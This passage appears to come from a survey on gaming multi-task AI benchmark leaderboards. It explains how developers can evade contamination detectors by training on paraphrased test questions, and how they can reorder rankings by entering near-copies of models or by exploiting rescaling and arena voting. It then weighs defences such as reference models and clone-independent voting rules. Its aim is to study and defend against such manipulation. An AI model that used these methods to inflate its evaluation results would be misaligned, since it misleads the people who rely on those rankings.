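Checking more tasks also produces more false alarms. If organisers test each MMLU subject separately with a 5% false-alarm rate, an unmanipulated model has about a 95% chance of failing at least one of the 57 tests, assuming the errors are independent. To avoid this, organisers would have to require stronger evidence before flagging a model, and they would then miss more real manipulation.

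A developer can avoid many detectors by training on reworded test questions instead of the originals. Xiao and Cheng's audit flagged 75% of the models trained on the original test set for several passes, but none of those trained on paraphrased questions. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions did reveal this training. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), which checked 31 open models, warns that its method may also miss reworded or reformatted data.

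Xiao and Cheng's audit also did not flag either of the two models trained only on a benchmark's official training set. They count this as a success, because such training is legitimate by the usual standards. But it is also an obvious way to raise a score on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that organisers generally can't detect training on similar questions. If they are right, having to train on 45 subjects instead of 16 adds little to the risk of getting caught.

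Small gains are also harder to detect. Xiao and Cheng estimate that the smallest effects their audit can reliably detect are between 0.034 and 0.050, depending on the benchmark. To come first by mean score in the five-task suite, T could raise its score on task 1 from 0.10 to 0.96, which anyone reading the results would notice. To come first by mean win rate, it could gain just over 0.04 on each of four tasks, which the audit might miss even if the developer had used the original test questions.

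## Changing the ranking by adding models or rescaling tasks

Every value of k so far is for a fixed list of models. The list changes on many leaderboards, and a developer who can enter extra models may be able to raise the target model's rank without training it. The ranking can also change if the scores on one task become more or less spread out, even if the models stay in the same order on that task.

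### How an extra model can reverse two others

Take a new suite of five tasks on which A does better than B on three tasks and B does better on two. With only these two models on the list, A leads the Borda count by 3 points to 2. B's developer then enters another model, C:

| Place | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B |
| 2nd | B | C |
| 3rd | C | A |

A now gets 2 points on each of the first three tasks and none on the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point on each of the first three and 2 on each of the other two, for a total of 7. C gets a total of 2. B now ranks first, although A's and B's scores on the tasks, and therefore their means, haven't changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. The Borda count therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of A and B not depend on C.

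Every model that ranks above C on a task gains a point there. A and B both gain one on tasks 1 to 3, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, but only B gains one on tasks 4 and 5. An extra model therefore narrows the gap by the number of tasks on which it ranks below B and above A, minus the number on which it ranks below A and above B. If B beat A on no task, no extra model could narrow the gap.

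C ranks directly below B on all five tasks, as a slightly worse version of B would. B's developer might already have one, such as an earlier or compressed model.

Under pairwise majority, adding a model cannot reverse the result between A and B, but it can create a cycle. Suppose C comes first on task 1 and the other tasks stay as they are. C then beats A on tasks 1, 4 and 5, B beats C on four tasks, and A still beats B. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, and all three models tie under Copeland's rule. This is harder to arrange, because C has to beat the leader on a majority of tasks, which a slightly worse version of B can't do if B already loses to the leader.

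### Combining extra models with training

In the five-task suite from the earlier sections, T is last on every task, so extra models alone cannot lift it above A. They become useful once the developer has trained T on something. The best ones score between A and T on the trained tasks and below T on all the others. If the developer starts with task 1, this is what it takes to put T first or tied for first by mean win rate:

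| Tasks T is trained on | Extra models needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 |

The 4 in the first row is k as Gordienko and colleagues define it. A developer with eleven spare entries needs to train T on only one task, the same number as under the mean.

### How far real rankings can move

Zhang and Hardt measured how much changes like these could alter existing leaderboards. They define sensitivity as the largest change in the ranking they can produce without changing how any task orders the models being compared. They report it in two ways: the share of model pairs that swap places, and the furthest any model moves as a fraction of the furthest it could move.

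One experiment tested how adding models affects the rankings on eleven ordinal suites that use mean win rate. It first ranked the top 20% of models on each suite only against each other. It then searched the other 80% for the group of models whose addition would change that order the most. On more than half of the suites, at least one model moved at least half of the possible distance in the ranking.

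Some of the lists are short, so half of the possible distance can be a small change in rank. Seven of the suites test 26 image generators each, so the top 20% is about five models and half the distance is two places. On a HELM suite with 67 models, the top 20% is about 13 models and half the distance is six places. The search also picked the most disruptive group it could find among dozens of models, and such a group is unlikely to be added by chance. But because the search was approximate, an even more disruptive group may exist.

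Adding one model can change the order of the others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by combining their places in accuracy, speed and answer length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

Adding a model cannot change anyone else's mean score, so Zhang and Hardt tested cardinal suites differently. They calculated what would happen if the organisers replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays correct, a model that scored s would now score, on average,

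αs + (1 − α)p,

where p is the score it would get if all the answers were random. Every difference between two models shrinks by the factor α, but their order stays the same. The task simply has less influence on the mean.

In an earlier example, X scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on three tasks, and Y scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. Y led on the mean because its 0.60 advantage on the last task outweighed X's combined 0.20 advantage on the other two. If three quarters of the last task's answers were random, Y's advantage there would shrink to 0.15, and X would take the lead.

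Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would change the ranking most in each of seven suites. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which then averaged six tasks, 54% of pairs of models swapped places, and one model moved 86% of the possible distance. As few as 1% of a task's answers had to stay correct, which is almost the same as dropping the task, and a ranking probably should change when a task is dropped. More worryingly, 13% of pairs still swapped when at least half of the answers on every task had to stay correct.

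Developers normally can't add noise to a benchmark, but organisers change the spread of scores whenever they choose a metric or rescale one. If the rescaling depends on which models are listed, adding a model can change the order of the others even when scores are averaged. Suppose organisers rescale each task so that the best listed model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. P scores 0.80 and 0.60 on two tasks, Q scores 0.60 and 0.70, and the weakest model scores 0.40 on both. After rescaling, P leads Q by 1.67 to 1.50 in total. Q's developer then enters a model that scores 0 on the first task and 0.50 on the second. This raises Q's rescaled score on the first task from 0.50 to 0.75, and Q now leads by 1.75 to 1.67.

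### Why diverse suites are less stable

Zhang and Hardt compared sensitivity with diversity, which measures how much the tasks disagree. To calculate it, they add up each model's places across all the tasks. If the tasks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If the tasks disagree, the totals are close together. With m tasks and n models, diversity is

1 − 12Σ / (m²(n³ − n)),

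where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. It is 0 when all the tasks give the same ranking and close to 1 when the rankings are random. In the example with A, B and C, the totals are 9, 8 and 13, so Σ is 14 and the diversity is 0.72.

More diverse suites were more sensitive. When sensitivity was the share of model pairs that swapped order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for cardinal suites and 0.61 for ordinal ones. When it was the furthest that any model moved in the ranking, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs could swap, compared with 0.82 and 54% for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhang and Hardt had to estimate missing scores, which they suggest partly explains the weaker correlation for ordinal suites.

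Part of this trade-off follows from arithmetic. If model A ranks above model B on every task, adding models or changing the task weights cannot put B ahead. Organisers could make a ranking perfectly stable by using one task, or many that always agree, but that would defeat the purpose of a multi-task suite.

The experiments don't show whether averaging or counting wins is more stable, because the two kinds of suite faced different changes.

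### Adding copies to an arena

LM Arena and similar sites usually turn users' votes between pairs of answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that this method ranks models exactly as the Borda count does when every pair of models has the same number of votes. When the numbers are unequal, the two rankings can differ.

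Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, therefore expected arenas to share the Borda count's weakness. They took over 100,000 LM Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the one whose copies would help it most, then added up to ten copies with the same wins and losses as the original. One model rose from 19th place to 4th. Most gains were between 1 and 7 places, and the average was 2.74. Models just below a cluster with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move.

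These jumps may be larger than a developer could achieve in practice. If the Bradley-Terry model described users' choices perfectly and there were unlimited votes, copies could never reverse the order of two models, because the stronger one would do better against every opponent. The attack relies on irregular results, such as a target doing unusually well against one opponent, and while some of these are real, others are luck. The data has only about 67 votes per pair of models, so a measured win rate can easily be wrong by 0.06. Fleisig and colleagues' method repeats each lucky result up to ten times, whereas real copies would get new votes.

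They did not try the attack on a live site. They expect it would take more copies to have the same effect on LM Arena's main text ranking, which has over 5 million votes and about 300 models. They also looked at the effect of model families that were already on the list. Including a family could shift another model by up to four places. For example, the presence of other Claude models moved Claude 3 Sonnet up two places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts but not all.

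### Entering several versions of one model

A developer can also benefit from copies of its own model because each copy gets its own votes, and one may come first by luck. If ten equally good models compete, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters its model five times, that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. They prove that when there are enough models and votes, another copy helps any developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first.

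To estimate how much an extra copy of a model could improve its rank, researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The biggest gains were in specialised rankings such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The very best and worst models gained almost nothing.

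Averaging scores does not prevent a developer from benefiting by entering several slightly different versions of one model. If a model's scores on the five HELM Capabilities tasks each had a standard error of about 0.014, the luckiest of ten equally good versions would score about 0.01 above its true mean, which is twice the gap between the top two models. The real gain would be smaller, since versions of one model answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right.

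Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model can receive a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. The two copies in *The Leaderboard Illusion* scored 1,052 and 1,069. Under this rule, the second copy would have kept its 1,069 only if the researchers had ranked it above the first. Otherwise, both would have received 1,052. A developer cannot know in advance which copy will score higher, so entering two is on average no better than entering one.

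In the simulations, the average gain from copies fell to almost zero, although a few models could still gain about two places. The final rankings were also more accurate, except when developers' rankings of their own models were very poor.

The remedy has its own problems:

- An unlucky score for one model can pull down a better-scoring model from the same developer.
- A developer may therefore rank its models dishonestly. If it cares most about winning among open-weight models, it can put its open model first to protect it, even though its closed model is better. Correcting the scores separately for each category removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in a different order in different categories.
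- A developer can enter copies one after another, placing each new one above the last until one is lucky.

The method also depends on knowing which models come from the same developer, so someone with several accounts could get around it.

### What other defences cost

The simplest defence is to limit entries. If each developer in the five-task suite could enter only one extra model, T's developer would still have to train T on three tasks. But many developers have good reasons to list several models, such as offering different sizes. Allowing one model per account would have cut the BIG-Bench Hard list from 4,507 models to 718.

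Fleisig and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to results among low-ranked models. They adapt a version of the Borda count in which first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. Nauru uses this version in elections, and tactical nominations seem to have worked less well there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count. In the example with A, B and C, A would stay ahead by 3.67 points to 3.5, and B's developer would need three copies of C to overtake A.

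On the arena data, the best version of this weighting reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, and the weighting changed the order of some models even without manipulation. At full strength, the weighting raised the average gain to 4.39.

Organisers could instead compare every model with a fixed set of reference models. New entries would then not affect the other models' win rates. Training would also be less effective, because overtaking a rival would no longer lower the rival's win rate. If the four original models in the five-task suite were the references, T would have to train on all five tasks, instead of four, to tie with A.

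The choice of references matters a lot, though. If C were the only reference in the example with A, B and C, B would come first, because it beats C on all five tasks, while A beats C on only three. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings by AI judges were highly sensitive to the choice of baseline model. References also go out of date, because all models that beat every reference on every task would tie. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that a reference model works best when it is about as capable as the models being compared. Organisers would have to replace the references as models improved, and each replacement could change the order of existing models.

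Some voting rules are designed to ignore near-copies. In voting theory, candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, as all five tasks do with B and C. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) describes several rules, including Ranked Pairs, under which adding clones should not affect the outcome for the other candidates. Ranked Pairs goes through the majority results from the most one-sided to the closest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. In the example, it keeps A first.

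Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, treat this property as protection against candidates who manipulate an election by adding similar candidates. The property doesn't cover every added model. In the version of the example where C comes first on task 1, C is no longer a clone of B. Two results are then equally close, and the tie-breaking method used with Ranked Pairs decides whether A or B wins.

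Ranked Pairs also protects less against training on the suite's tasks than mean win rate does. It always ranks a Condorcet winner (a model that beats every other model head-to-head on a majority of tasks) first, so training on just over half of the suite is enough to put a model at the top.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to rate models in a way that ignores exact copies of models and tasks. It treats evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task, preferring tasks that separate the two models. A model's rating is how much a player's expected result would change if they switched to that model at the game's most stable equilibrium. Computing the ratings requires solving a series of optimisation problems, which standard software can do.

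On LiveBench, a suite of 18 tasks, four models with different strengths tied for first place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was good at generating code, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. The tie may describe the models fairly, but a customer who wants to know which one is best gets no answer. A developer might be able to join the leading group by training on a single task, though Marris and colleagues did not test this.

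The guarantee covers only exact copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar method with up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts chosen to distort the ranking. That method's ratings lost accuracy only gradually, while Elo ratings became increasingly skewed.

### Whether resistance to training is enough

Mean win rate resists training well but is open to extra models. How serious this is depends on the numbers of models and tasks. Training on one task narrows the target's gap to a rival by at most as many Borda points as there are models. Adding a model narrows it by at most the number of tasks on which the target already beats that rival. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, training on one task can narrow the gap by thousands of points, while an extra model narrows it by fewer than 24. On HELM MMLU, with 22 models and 57 tasks, a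 target that beats the leader on 25 tasks could gain up to 25 points on it from one slightly worse sibling, but at most 22 from training on a single task.

So extra models are most useful on short lists with many tasks, and to a target that already beats the leader fairly often.

Unlike secret training, extra models are visible. Organisers can recalculate the ranking without a developer's other entries and see whether its best model drops. A drop would not prove manipulation, because families of models submitted in good faith can affect the ranking too, but the check takes little computing. Organisers who choose all the models themselves can prevent most of the problem, so they benefit from mean win rate's resistance to manipulation through training.

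On an open leaderboard with a short list of models, pairwise majority may be safer. For the top six models on MMLU, it resisted manipulation through training almost as well as mean win rate, and adding models cannot change which model wins any existing pair. But the backup rule for breaking cycles would also have to resist manipulation through added models. The Borda count would not, because adding models can change the order it gives to the existing ones.
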